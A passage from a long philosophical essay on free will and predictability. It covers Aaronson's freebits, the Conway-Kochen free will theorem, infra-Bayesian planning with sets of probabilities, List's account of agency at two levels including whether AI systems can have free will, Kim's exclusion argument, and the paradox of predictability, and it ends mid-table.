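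The no-cloning theorem covers only unknown states. Anyone who knows how a qubit was prepared can prepare another in the same way. Cryptographers use the theorem to send secret keys, because an eavesdropper who measures the qubits in transit leaves traces. In a few special cases, they have also shown how to design a quantum object that produces outputs when queried but hides the information needed to predict its later outputs. Aaronson wonders whether a brain could hide such information in a similar way.

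### From the early universe to a neuron

Aaronson calls a qubit a freebit if even the most complete physical description of it involves Knightian uncertainty. An ordinary digit that nobody has looked at is not a freebit, since a predictor could read it. Most qubits are not freebits either. Suppose a laser in the next room emits photons, the particles of light, whose polarisations are slightly unpredictable because the laser's settings drift. A predictor can measure the laser and calculate the photons' states without touching them. Aaronson calls a fact of this kind, which someone could have measured harmlessly beforehand, a past macroscopic determinant. A qubit with such a determinant at any point in its history is not a freebit.

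That leaves only states that have remained undisturbed since the early universe. No known law specifies the universe's initial state or gives probabilities for the possible ones, and the no-cloning theorem prevents the predictor from learning a freebit's state by measuring it.

The cosmic microwave background is the obvious place to look. Its photons date from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and many have reached the Earth without interacting with anything on the way. Andrew Foland, commenting on Aaronson's blog, objected that the universe before then was a hot plasma, which physicists understand well, so the plasma should play the same part as the laser and cut the photons off from anything earlier. Aaronson answered that he distrusts arguments from heat alone, because Stephen Hawking made a similar argument about radiation from black holes, and it now seems that this radiation can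 carry detailed information. Aaronson admitted that a closer study of the plasma might rule the photons out. He also has no good answer for the case of someone at the bottom of a deep mine, who is presumably still free even though the photons don't reach them.

The freebit then has to affect what someone does. In Aaronson's example, a photon strikes an electron in the brain, which slightly shifts a few molecules next to a sodium channel, a gate in the wall of a neuron. The channel opens when it would otherwise have stayed shut, the neuron fires, and other neurons fire in response. Neuroscientists already model the opening of these channels as random, but one of them, Christof Koch, has said nobody knows how much of the randomness comes from quantum events and how much from the ordinary jostling of molecules.

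The photon has to affect the decision fairly quickly. A delay of ten seconds would be fine, but after a year it would be absurd to connect the two. The photon also can't change anything else that a predictor could measure, because the predictor could then learn about the photon from that change without measuring the brain.

### What would refute the picture

Aaronson claims only that freebits are consistent with known physics and that discoveries could refute the idea. The plainest refutation would be a machine that predicted people's choices as reliably as astronomers predict comets, or at least gave accurate probabilities for those choices. Physicists could also refute it by finding a simple description of the universe's initial state, though uncertainty about our own place in the universe might remain. Or they could trace every photon that matters to a brain back to something like the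 laser. Biologists could refute it by showing that brains take far too long to amplify quantum events, or that the events leave readable traces elsewhere.

Current forecasts of human choices are far from good enough. In one experiment, researchers used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, at least four seconds in advance, and were right about 60% of the time. Aaronson wrote a simple program that predicted which of two keys a user would press next, using only the pattern of earlier presses, and it was right about 70% of the time.

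Showing that uncertainty is not Knightian is much easier than showing that it is. To rule out Knightian uncertainty, one needs a model that gives probabilities for any question one asks, has done well in repeated tests, and traces those probabilities to known quantum events. Physicists have such models for many systems of particles. Nobody has a test that would show uncertainty is Knightian, since someone can always suggest that a better theory would supply the missing probabilities.

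### Programs that anyone can copy

Digital computers are mechanistic, however clever the program. Their memories hold ordinary bits, which an observer can read without changing them. A predictor can copy the program and its memory, trace every step, and run the copy again from the same state. If the computer contains a quantum random-number generator, the predictor can still calculate the probabilities. Even if a program passes for a human in conversation, anyone who has its code can check that its replies are the ones the code produces.

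This conclusion depends on what the predictor can obtain. Someone who talks to the program without seeing its code is in much the same position as the visitors to Hadley's tea-drinker. A copy of the program behaves like the original only if it receives the same inputs, so a predictor who cannot foresee what users will type knows only how the program would respond to each possible input.

Aaronson also concludes that if engineers could run a human brain as a program, deleting the last copy should count as murder, because it would destroy something irreplaceable. He thinks deleting one of several identical copies would be at worst like damaging property, since the others could restore it. He can therefore explain why killing a person might be worse than deleting a program without saying which is conscious. A backup will be less reassuring to those who think each copy's own experiences matter.

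### Can't a predictor always choose some probability?

Many Bayesians, who express uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, think Knightian uncertainty is just a probability calculation that hasn't been finished. One standard argument concerns betting. If someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, they pay $1.20 for a certain dollar. To avoid sure losses like this, their prices have to obey the rules of probability.

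This argument assumes that for every ticket there is one price at which a person would either buy or sell. Aaronson rejects that assumption. Someone who thinks only that the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.7 can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for less than 20 cents, sell it for more than 70 cents, and decline to trade in between, without being exposed to a sure loss.

Under the LessWrong post *Quotes and Notes on Scott Aaronson's "The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine"*, one commenter objected that refusing a bet is also a choice, and that it would be stupid to turn down an even chance of winning at thousand-to-one odds. That is true, but someone with a range of probabilities need not turn it down. If their lowest probability of rain is 0.2, a one-dollar bet on rain at those odds has an expected profit of at least 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 1 = $199.20. They would decline only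 bets that are good at some probabilities in the range and bad at others.

The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected that probabilities describe what a mind knows. Before checking whether 103,993 was prime, he gave it a 20% chance. It is prime, and the 20% described only what he knew. He thought Knightian uncertainty was a further confusion about one's own probabilities, and that it was a mistake to treat it as something physical. Aaronson replied that when a bear is chasing him, he wants to know what it will do, and doesn't much care whether its aggression is in the bear or in his understanding of bears. Likewise, he wants to know whether anyone could find out a given fact, and if not, why not.

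That is a fair reply for a question about prediction. But Yudkowsky's objection is a useful warning against thinking of freebits as a special substance. A freebit is an ordinary qubit, distinguished only by a history that leaves no one able to know its state.

Another commenter imagined a person whose only freebit sits in a box at absolute zero, and asked why a superintelligence would not treat all the freebit's possible states as equally likely. In reply, Aaronson supposes that there are two distant planets just like ours, and that the person makes one choice on planet A and the other on planet B. A forecaster might give each choice a probability of one half. Someone then reports a planet C, which is nearly the same and where the person made the same choice as on B. The forecaster should change the probabilities to one third and two thirds only if C is similar enough to count, and rational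 people could disagree about that with no way to settle it.

The commenter replied that the symmetry is between the qubit's possible states, so reports from other planets are irrelevant. This seems a reasonable way to guess the probability for a single qubit, but it does not make the guess reliable, and small disagreements add up over many freebits. If one forecaster gives each of 10,000 independent freebits a 0.5 probability of coming out as 1, and another gives each 0.55, the first expects 5,000 ones and the second expects 5,500. Each total has a standard deviation of only about 50, so the two forecasts hardly overlap.

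A more ambitious Bayesian could use a universal prior, which covers every computer program that might be producing the behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. If the true program Q is |Q| bits long, the prior gives any sequence of observations at least 2^(−|Q|) times the probability that Q gives it. The predictor can therefore make only a limited number of serious mistakes, roughly proportional to |Q|, before its forecasts are about as good as those of someone who knew Q from the start. Aaronson accepts the mathematics but doubts that it helps with people. If a brain needs 10¹⁴ bits to describe, about one for each synapse, that is roughly 40,000 bits for each second of an 80-year life, enough to keep surprising the predictor throughout. But the limit on mistakes is only a maximum, and the predictor might learn most of what matters much sooner.

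### Weather and gerbils

The weather is also chaotic, but people don't generally consider it free. Aaronson thinks its unpredictability is probably ordinary randomness, which probabilities can describe. Suppose a supercomputer uses measurements of the atmosphere as fine as quantum mechanics allows to calculate a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. An extra butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%, which averages over many small disturbances. A neuron, by contrast, fires only if the sum of its incoming signals exceeds a threshold, so a tiny change at the right moment might considerably affect the probability of a decision.

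This difference is plausible but remains a guess. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that the heat of trillions of molecules bouncing around inside every cell should swamp the effect of a few photons. Aaronson replied that the heat prevents prediction only if the brain can't be separated into a part that computes and a part that just supplies random noise, and that nobody knows whether it can. Even if freebits had some effect, it's unclear how much they would matter. If they could only move the probability of an action between 0.49 and 0.51, a predictor would lose very little by ignoring them.

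In the objection Aaronson takes most seriously, a computer runs a deterministic program that is as intelligent as a person. Sensors track a gerbil in a box across the room, and the program uses the gerbil's movements to break ties between options that seem equally good. If the gerbil is unpredictable in the Knightian sense, then so are some of the program's decisions. But disconnecting the gerbil would make the program mechanistic without changing its intelligence. It is hard to believe that the gerbil, which knows nothing of the program's conversations, gave the program its freedom.

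Aaronson replies that the gerbil is part of the program's surroundings, like the questions that people send in, so one can unplug it. In a brain, though, it might be impossible to replace the source of noise without changing memory or thought. Robots that copied the brain in ever finer detail would eventually have to measure quantum states, and so disturb them. Whether anything at that scale matters to thought is a question for neuroscience.

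This explains why a brain might be harder to copy than the program, but not why noise that nobody can remove should give a person any more control than noise from a gerbil. Aaronson claims only that Knightian freedom is necessary for free will, not that it is sufficient. He borrows a suggestion about control from the philosopher Carl Hoefer. The basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so we might say that a person's choice today explains the earlier state of a photon, instead of the other way round. Aaronson allows this only for microscopic facts that nothing has yet recorded, so nobody can change the known past. But a sceptic may object that this changes only the description, since the events are the same either way.

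### The free will theorem

People often cite another result about freedom and quantum mechanics, which the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen published as *The Free Will Theorem* in 2006 and strengthened in *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (2008). It concerns particles whose spin, measured along any direction, is −1, 0 or 1, so that its square is 0 or 1. The stronger version has three premises:

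- **SPIN.** If someone measures the squared spin of such a particle along three perpendicular directions, the results are 1, 0 and 1 in some order.
- **TWIN.** It is possible to prepare two such particles so that their squared spins along the same direction always agree, however far apart the particles are.
- **MIN.** When two experimenters are too far apart for light to pass between them in time, each can freely choose what to measure, and neither choice affects the other's particle.

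SPIN and TWIN follow from quantum mechanics. The original version had the premise FIN instead of MIN. FIN is the premise, implied by relativity, that information cannot travel faster than some finite speed.

Experimenter A measures particle a along one of 40 sets of three perpendicular directions, and experimenter B measures particle b along one of 33 single directions. *Quantum Mechanics* (2010) explains how a contradiction follows if earlier facts and the experimenters' choices of what to measure together determine the results. With the earlier facts fixed, MIN implies that b's result for a direction x can't depend on which other two directions A measures along with x. TWIN requires a's result for x to match b's, so a's result can't depend on those other two directions either.

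Each of the 33 directions then has a single fixed value, 0 or 1. By SPIN, two perpendicular directions can never both have the value 0, and three perpendicular directions can never all have the value 1. Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that no assignment of values to all directions obeys these rules, and 33 well-chosen directions are enough to rule one out. The particles' responses therefore cannot be a function of the past. As *A Unified Scientific Basis for Inference* (2012) puts the theorem, if the experimenters' choices are not a function of the information accessible to them, the particles' responses are not either.

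Critics object that this proof assumes the kind of indeterminism it seems to establish. According to *Free Will and Quantum Mechanics* (2020), the proof requires the experimenters to be free to choose their directions independently of each other and of the universe's past. A determinist denies that anyone can do this, and so can accept the proof without accepting that the particles are free. The theorem shows that if there is some indeterminism in the experimenters, there is also some in the particles, but it gives no reason to think the experimenters have any.

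Versions with weaker assumptions answer part of this criticism. Conway and Kochen describe a modified theorem that does not need free choice, and *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022) also derives the contradiction without it. Aaronson points out that dice could set the directions just as well as people could. The choices only need to be independent of whatever fixes the particles' responses. A determinist can still imagine a universe whose history fixed both the choices and the responses in exactly the right combination. No experiment could rule that out, but the same kind of assumption could be used to defend any theory against any evidence. Deterministic pilot-wave theories avoid the contradiction differently, by letting a choice in one place instantly affect a distant particle.

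Even if we accept every premise, the theorem doesn't show that the particles have Knightian freedom. Quantum mechanics supplies a probability for each possible result, so the responses are random and not arbitrary. Aaronson thinks "freshly-generated randomness theorem" would have been a better name.

### Planning with a set of probabilities

Someone who has to deal with a system that is free in Aaronson's sense can still make useful forecasts, by replacing the single probability with a set of them. Suppose a festival organiser has booked a singer who often walks out. The singer's brain is so finely balanced that they will perform with probability 0.7 if a certain freebit comes out as 1, and with probability 0.2 if it comes out as 0. If q is the probability of a 1, then

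P(the singer performs) = 0.7q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.5q.

Nobody can find out q, which might be anything from 0 to 1, so the organiser knows only that the probability of a performance lies between 0.2 and 0.7. Aaronson thinks such sets of possible probabilities should have no gaps. If both 0.2 and 0.7 are possible, so is 0.45, because for all we know the process was chosen by a fair coin flip between one that gives 0.2 and one that gives 0.7.

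The organiser can rely on the singer, hire a different act, or keep the singer on the bill and pay a band to stand by. The table gives the profit in thousands of dollars, where p is the probability that the singer performs.

| Plan | Singer performs | Singer walks out | Expected profit | Lowest, at p = 0.2 | Highest, at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the singer | 120 | −40 | 160p − 40 | −8 | 72 |
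| Hire a different act | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pay a band to stand by | 45 | 15 | 30p + 15 | 21 | 36 |

A worst-case planner finds the lowest expected profit for each plan and chooses the plan whose lowest is highest. Here, that plan is paying the band to stand by, which has an expected profit of at least 21 whatever the true probability is. A planner who instead used a probability of 0.45, the middle of the range, would rely on the singer, because that has an expected profit of 32, compared with 28.5 for the standby band.

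Knowing the range is much better than knowing nothing. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest expected profits would be −40, 20 and 15, and the worst-case planner would drop the singer altogether. Experience can also contradict the range. If the probability stays between 0.2 and 0.7 every night, then over 1,000 nights the singer should almost certainly perform on more than 15% and fewer than 75% of them. Within the range, the share could keep drifting, as in Buchak's sequence.

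Worst-case planning can lower expected income. If the true probability is 0.6, the cautious organiser expects to make 33, when relying on the singer would have brought in 56. The decision also depends heavily on the lower end of the range. If that were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the standby plan could bring in as little as 19.5, and a worst-case planner should hire a different act. Someone who can't justify a single probability may find it just as hard to justify the exact ends of a range.

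In 2020, the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents based on sets of probabilities. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with hypotheses that each give a probability to everything the agent might observe, and the usual guarantees that it will learn depend on one of them being true. But an agent much smaller than the world can't store a complete description of it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probabilities, so it can be incomplete. It might limit the singer's probability of performing on any given night to between 0.2 and 0.7 and leave everything else open, and it is true as long as the real probabilities are in the set. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result.

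Learning from evidence is harder with a set of probabilities. Those that looked worst when the organiser made a plan may not be the worst for the situation that later arises, so an organiser who recalculates from scratch may abandon the plan that was best overall. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by keeping two extra numbers for each member of the set. The first is how probable that member made the evidence so far, and the second is how much the agent could have expected to gain in the situations that did not arise.

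*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the theory to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. According to its title, they do better than conventional agents in the worst case, which is what they aim for under the theory.

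## Whether a whole can settle what its parts leave open

Aaronson traces a person's unpredictability to particles whose states nobody can learn. Other philosophers have looked at how an agent's parts are organised and asked whether someone could know everything about the parts and still not know what the whole will do. The English philosopher C. D. Broad defined this possibility in *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), and people still use his definition.

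### Broad's archangel

Broad thought that predicting a whole requires knowing both how each part behaves by itself and the law by which their behaviours combine. Someone who knows how much water each of two taps delivers alone can't deduce how much they deliver together, because taps that share a pipe may each run more slowly when both are open. We know a general law of combination for forces and motions, so someone who has never seen a clock can work out what it will do from the arrangement of its springs and wheels. Broad called theories of this kind mechanistic.

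Broad called a whole's behaviour emergent if nobody could deduce it "even in theory" from complete knowledge of how its parts are arranged and how they behave alone and in other wholes. His most plausible example was silver chloride. As far as anyone then knew, no study of silver, chlorine or their other compounds would reveal the properties of silver chloride. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" that could do any calculation and see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel would have to examine samples of silver chloride to find out how it behaves.

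Chemistry was a poor example, since physicists began to derive chemical bonds from quantum mechanics two years later. The definition doesn't depend on that example, but it doesn't make anything undetermined either. Broad wrote that silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride, because whenever they combine in that way, the result has those properties. The archangel lacks only a law of nature, which it can learn from samples. An agent's emergent behaviour might surprise its builders at first, but if the laws governing it were deterministic, a replay would produce the same behaviour.

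### Supervenience and two kinds of emergence

Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if no two possible cases differ in the first without differing in the second. The picture on a screen supervenes on its pixels, for example, because the picture can't change unless some pixel does. Determination has the same form of definition, but supervenience usually relates facts at a single moment, whereas determinism relates earlier facts to later ones.

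The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (2009), in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, argues that emergence needs supervenience. If the same parts in the same arrangement randomly had or lacked a property, it would be hard to see why anyone should say the property emerges from them. He allows that a probabilistic version, with stable chances, is coherent.

Emergence is weak if the behaviour of the whole follows from the facts about its parts but surprises people, or is too hard for them to calculate. A traffic jam that creeps backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards is weakly emergent. Emergence is strong if the behaviour can't differ unless the parts do, but nobody could deduce it from them even in principle. The usual candidate is conscious experience. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white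 room and knows every physical fact about colour vision, but doesn't know what it is like to see red. Usage varies, and *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* defines emergence as novel and robust behaviour, so behaviour can be both emergent and deducible.

Even under strong emergence, a decision cannot vary independently of the parts, their arrangement and the laws. An argument that a whole can be undetermined when its parts are determined therefore needs a basis other than strong emergence.

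### One system at two levels

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, the philosopher Christian List (2011) distinguishes what is possible at the physical level of description from what is possible for an agent. He argues that determinism implies an agent can never do otherwise only if we assume that when one future is physically possible, only one action is possible for the agent. He rejects that assumption.

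Write hₜ for the part of a microscopically detailed history h up to time t. Determinism then means that, for all possible histories and times,

hₜ = h′ₜ implies h = h′.

Let σ be a function that assigns a macro-state to each micro-state. Psychological macro-states include wanting chocolate and believing there is some in the kitchen. They supervene on micro-states, but many arrangements of neurons can give rise to the same one, so σ is many-to-one. Applying σ to every state in h gives a macro-history. List claims that the micro-histories can satisfy the condition above even when the macro-histories do not.

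A system with six micro-states is enough to show this. Suppose its rule takes each micro-state to exactly one successor, and an observer can see only whether the system is undecided, drinking tea or drinking coffee.

| Micro-state now | Micro-state next | Macro-state now | Macro-state next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Undecided | Tea |
| 2 | 5 | Undecided | Coffee |
| 3 | 2 | Tea | Undecided |
| 4 | 1 | Tea | Undecided |
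| 5 | 1 | Coffee | Undecided |
| 6 | 2 | Coffee | Undecided |

Tea and coffee each have a single successor at the macro-level, but "undecided" has two. The micro-histories 1, 3, 2, 5 and 2, 5, 1, 3 both begin in "undecided", but one continues with tea and the other with coffee, so the macro-level is not deterministic even though the micro-level is.

The table doesn't show how likely tea is. List points out that one can add probabilities by assigning one to each micro-history, as physicists do when they explain the behaviour of gases. Without them, the drink is arbitrary relative to the macro-state. List thinks this suits human choices, where an agent has several options and no random process selects among them.

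An observer can soon predict this system's choices. If it is undecided and then drinks tea, it must now be in micro-state 3, and from then on it alternates between coffee and tea. A system could stay unpredictable if infinitely many micro-states could realise its macro-state. For example, if the micro-state were an endless string of digits and the system used up one digit for each choice, no record of past choices would reveal the next.

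List defends his reading of "can" with an idea from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. On her account, "can" always means "can in view of certain facts", though we often leave those facts unstated. In view of the transport available, a traveller can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus, but in view of their budget they may only be able to take the bus. When people say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, they mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the position of every particle in his body.

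### List's conditions for machines

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), List applies this view to artificial agents. He proposes that an agent has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

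A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three conditions, and a sleepwalker does not. To test whether a machine meets them, List borrows a method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asks whether we can explain the machine's behaviour better by assuming that it does.

A computer's micro-level consists of the operations of its logic gates, and its macro-level of any goals and representations of its surroundings it has. Since the alternatives only have to exist at the macro-level, List doesn't think a deterministic algorithm rules them out. He doesn't require choices to be unpredictable either. His friends know that he dislikes alcohol and can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant, but the choice is still his.

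There is some evidence that AI systems meet the first condition. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that encode places and dates. He argues that we assume the second condition whenever we explain a system's behavior by its goals. If we explain why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping by citing what it was trying to do, we treat stopping as one of its options. Whether the car meets the third condition depends on whether its actions vary systematically with its goals and representations, or whether only the details of the algorithm explain them.

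The test is meant to exclude simple devices. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the best move, but we can also describe it without mentioning choice, as following a fixed rule that takes each board position to the next. List concedes in a footnote that stating this rule may require referring to the goal. A system passes only if it is so complex that explaining it without goals is infeasible in practice.

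That makes the verdict depend on how good our other explanations are. Suppose engineers found a usable mechanical explanation of a program that had previously counted as having free will. It would be odd if the program lost its free will when nothing in it had changed. List can answer that a good explanation is only evidence of a capacity. But he would then have to say what the capacity is, beyond something we find useful to assume.

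### Does the openness survive a closer look?

In the tea-and-coffee system, anyone who sees that the micro-state is 1 knows that tea comes next. Critics conclude that List's alternatives come only from leaving out detail. Jesús Zamora, commenting on List's summary of his argument in The Brains Blog's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, compares them to a weather report. A record of temperature, pressure and wind for every square metre of the Earth might not settle whether it will rain somewhere tomorrow. Two exact copies of a deterministic atmosphere would still have the same weather, so the record leaves the question open only because it is incomplete.

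Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, develop the objection with a video game. A player believes she can reach either of two later scenes. The present scene could have come from either of two strings of code, each leading to a different later scene, but only one string is running. A player who discovered this would conclude that she had never had a real alternative. They argue that List can say the agent could have done otherwise only if he lets either the past or the laws of nature vary. Some compatibilists openly defend doing this, but List does not. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a probabilistic model to argue from List's own assumptions that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise.

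List replies that the critics are only repeating that the micro-level is deterministic, which he grants. He holds that whether the macro-level is deterministic depends only on macro-states. He also thinks we should accept as real whatever our best explanations can't do without, and that options are as indispensable in psychology and economics as electrons are in physics. Adding or removing an option can change what economists predict people will do, even if nobody would have chosen that option. He and Marcus Pivato have also shown that a world could have infinitely many levels, deterministic at the even-numbered ones and indeterministic at the odd-numbered ones, with no bottom level that determines whether the world is deterministic.

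Cyr and Gilley answer that these sciences need only options that are open as far as anyone knows. This seems right for at least some agents. A chess program, for example, has to examine moves it will not make, and examining them affects its choice just as much if the program is deterministic.

The two sides agree about most of the facts, including that the micro-state determines the drink and the macro-state does not. They disagree about which state matters when we say that someone could have done otherwise, but a forecaster who can read the micro-state has no reason to ignore it.

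List's second and third conditions are also hard to satisfy together. If "undecided" can lead to either drink, nothing at the macro-level explains why the system had tea. Adding an intention to drink tea to the macro-state would explain it, but if that intention always leads to tea, the system no longer has an alternative. This is the luck objection applied at the macro-level, and List discusses a version of it. His example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could do no other when he refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have withdrawn it, but only refusing fitted his convictions, so reasons can make one action the rational one without making it the only possible one.

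This explains why Luther's refusal was in character. It is less helpful for explaining which drink someone chooses when they like tea and coffee equally. Even in Luther's case, the history in which he refuses and the one in which he gives in share the same macro-state before his decision, so until then they differ only in microscopic details.

### Openness in physics itself

List accepts that the physical world may be deterministic, but Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, deny that it is. They also reject a popular compromise they call determinism-plus-randomness, in which the brain is deterministic except when an occasional quantum event disturbs it. In their view, physical systems are always indefinite, and the present never fixes a single future.

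They give several reasons. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a particle can't have an exact position and an exact momentum at once, so the exact starting point Laplace imagined doesn't exist. The outcomes of individual quantum events seem to have no sufficient cause. A finite region can hold only a limited amount of information, so the early universe couldn't have encoded everything that happened later. For everyday objects, they cite the historian Marij van Strien, who found that physicists before quantum mechanics assumed determinism without ever establishing it.

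The historical point is good, but the others are weaker. Quantum mechanics replaces exact positions and momenta with a quantum state, which can itself be exact, and the paper accepts that the equation for its evolution has a unique solution. Indeterminism enters only with particular outcomes. The paper says Bell's theorem seems to rule out hidden causes for these outcomes, but pilot-wave theories are still an exception. The argument about information assumes that a state can fix the future only by containing a description of it, but a program a few lines long can print the digits of π forever without storing them.

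If physics does leave many outcomes open, something has to explain why people usually do what they mean to do. Potter and colleagues therefore think philosophers should ask where control comes from rather than where freedom comes from. Mitchell (2025), in *Undetermined*, answers that control comes from the whole organism. He is replying to the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who argues that people's biology and past experiences leave them no free will. Mitchell compares a decision with a judge's choice of sentence. No algorithm written in advance could take in the laws and precedents and return the right sentence, because the weight of each consideration depends on all the others, and the possible combinations are effectively endless. An organism likewise has to work out the weights as it goes along. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, concludes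 that choices made in this way are neither settled beforehand nor a matter of luck.

But a fixed rule can deal with endlessly many cases without listing them. A chess program evaluates positions that nobody has ever seen, and a deterministic program can adjust how much weight it gives to each feature of a position. So the need for judgement doesn't show that judgement is undetermined. In List's framework, the macro-level can be deterministic while the micro-level is not, if chance only ever moves a system between micro-states that realise the same macro-state. So Mitchell is also wrong to write that thinking could be deterministic only if the physical processes beneath it were completely deterministic.

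Organisation can also tame chance without removing it. Suppose that a relay passes on a yes-or-no signal and gets it wrong 10% of the time. If three such relays work independently and the majority decides, the result is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

With 11 relays, it is wrong only about three times in 10,000. Together, the relays nearly settle a result that each one leaves open. This is only weak emergence, because Broad's archangel could calculate these figures from the relays and how they are connected.

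If Mitchell's organism controls itself in this way, the complete facts about its parts and their arrangement still fix the probability of everything it does. If the organism instead settles what those facts leave to chance, it must act on its parts as an additional cause, which philosophers call downward causation.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim thinks emergent properties would be pointless if they brought no causal powers of their own, but he also regards downward causation as highly controversial. His best-known argument against it is the exclusion argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it, as the supervenience argument, among the objections to emergentism. Suppose that a committee member intends to vote yes and raises an arm. The argument then runs:

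1. The intention supervenes on a state of the member's brain but is not identical to it.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The arm's rising therefore has a sufficient physical cause, which is the brain state.
4. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless it has two independent ones, as when two bullets hit a victim at once.
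5. The rising of an arm is not like the two bullets.
6. Therefore the intention does not cause the arm to rise.

The same problem arises if intentions cause only other mental states. Those supervene on brain states too, so an intention could produce them only by producing the brain states they depend on. Anyone who accepts the other premises has to conclude that the intention either is the brain state or has no effects.

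Mitchell and his colleagues can reject the second premise, because in their view an undetermined event has no sufficient physical cause. But a critic can restate the premise to say that the physical facts fix the event's probability. If the agent changes that probability, then quantum mechanics should predict the wrong frequencies inside brains, and nobody has observed that. If the agent doesn't change it, it is unclear what the agent contributes. The agent might choose each outcome separately and still match the predicted frequencies overall, but Pereboom found that coincidence incredible.

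List rejects the fourth premise. For him, a mental state causes an action if the person would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in slightly different circumstances. The member's intention meets both conditions, so he counts it, rather than the exact brain state, as the cause. The exact brain state fails the first condition because if one neuron had fired a millisecond later, the brain state would have been different but the arm would still have risen.

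Kim's defenders can say that this shows only which cause is more useful to mention, and that the neurons still cause the action. List's account does fit how people influence each other, since anyone who wants to change a vote will do better with an argument than by interfering with neurons. However, an intention can make a difference in this sense even if the brain is deterministic, so the reply preserves a causal role for mental states without showing that they settle anything the brain's parts leave open.

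### Does indeterminism add any control?

*The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025), a commentary on a related paper by Potter and Mitchell, asks why anyone would want the power to act differently from how their character, desires and deliberation lead them to. It argues that the more these determine a choice, the more the choice belongs to the agent, and that chance can only weaken this connection. It adds that, on Potter and Mitchell's own account, an organism gains control by constraining the indeterminism in its parts, as the majority vote constrains the indeterminism in the relays.

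Mitchell could reply that indeterminism is only supposed to leave the organism something to decide, not to supply control. He also stresses that people shape their own characters over many years, for instance by learning self-control. But a deterministic agent could also decide things and shape its own character, because it could weigh reasons that nobody had weighed for it in advance, and what it learned could change how it weighed them next time.

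A difference remains when an organism's reasons don't favor one option. Mitchell notes that several options often look equally good and that an organism has to pick one without knowing which is best. Undetermined noise in the brain could then break the tie, as the gerbil does for Aaronson's program, but the organism would still have no more reason to take that option than any of the others.

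## Predictions that the agent can learn about

An agent whose decisions are fully determined can still make a forecast of its decision wrong if it learns the forecast in time and does something else. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, gives a program of a few lines that does this. It asks the user to predict whether it will choose "true" or "false", and then chooses the other. Even a user who has read the code and knows exactly how it works can't enter a correct prediction.

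Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. If the world is deterministic, Laplace's demon should be able to predict everything, including what such a program will print. But the program falsifies any prediction it receives, so it is unclear what would happen if the demon had to type in its answer.

### An equation with no solution

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, imagine two systems in a deterministic universe. One of them, S₂, will choose between 0 and 1 at a certain time, like a voter in a referendum. The other, S₁, must write down a prediction of that choice some time before. S₁ has perfect information and as much computing power as it needs, so ignorance and slowness can't be what defeats it. If P is the number S₁ writes and A is S₂'s action, the task is to make

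P = A.

Now suppose that S₂ learns P before acting, and that it is contrapredictive. Then A = not-P, and the task becomes

P = not-P,

which has no solution. If S₁ writes 0, S₂ chooses 1, and if S₁ writes 1, S₂ chooses 0.

This does not make anything undetermined. The story just leaves out what S₁ does when it can't find an answer. If it writes 0 by default, then P is 0, A is 1, and the initial state of the universe determines both. S₁ can even know this beforehand. Knowing that the action will be 1 doesn't help it write the correct number, because writing 1 would make the action 0.

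An external predictor doesn't have this difficulty. It works out that S₁ will write 0 and that S₂ will therefore choose 1, so it correctly predicts 1. The predictor can be inside the universe, such as a friend in the next room who knows how both systems work and keeps the prediction from them.

### A prediction is also an event

Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. Let U₀ be the state of the universe at the start. Because the universe is deterministic, U₀ fixes both what S₁ writes and what S₂ does:

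P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀).

An external predictor adds a third unknown, its prediction P*, and a third equation, P* = A. This equation is easy to satisfy because nothing else constrains P*. An embedded predictor has to satisfy P = A, which adds a third equation but no new unknown. The first two equations already determine P and A, so whether they match depends on the laws and the situation.

When S₂ learns the prediction, its action may depend on it, so that A = f(P). A correct prediction is then a solution of P = f(P). With two options, there are only four ways in which an agent can respond:

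| Agent | Action if the prediction is 0 | Action if the prediction is 1 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
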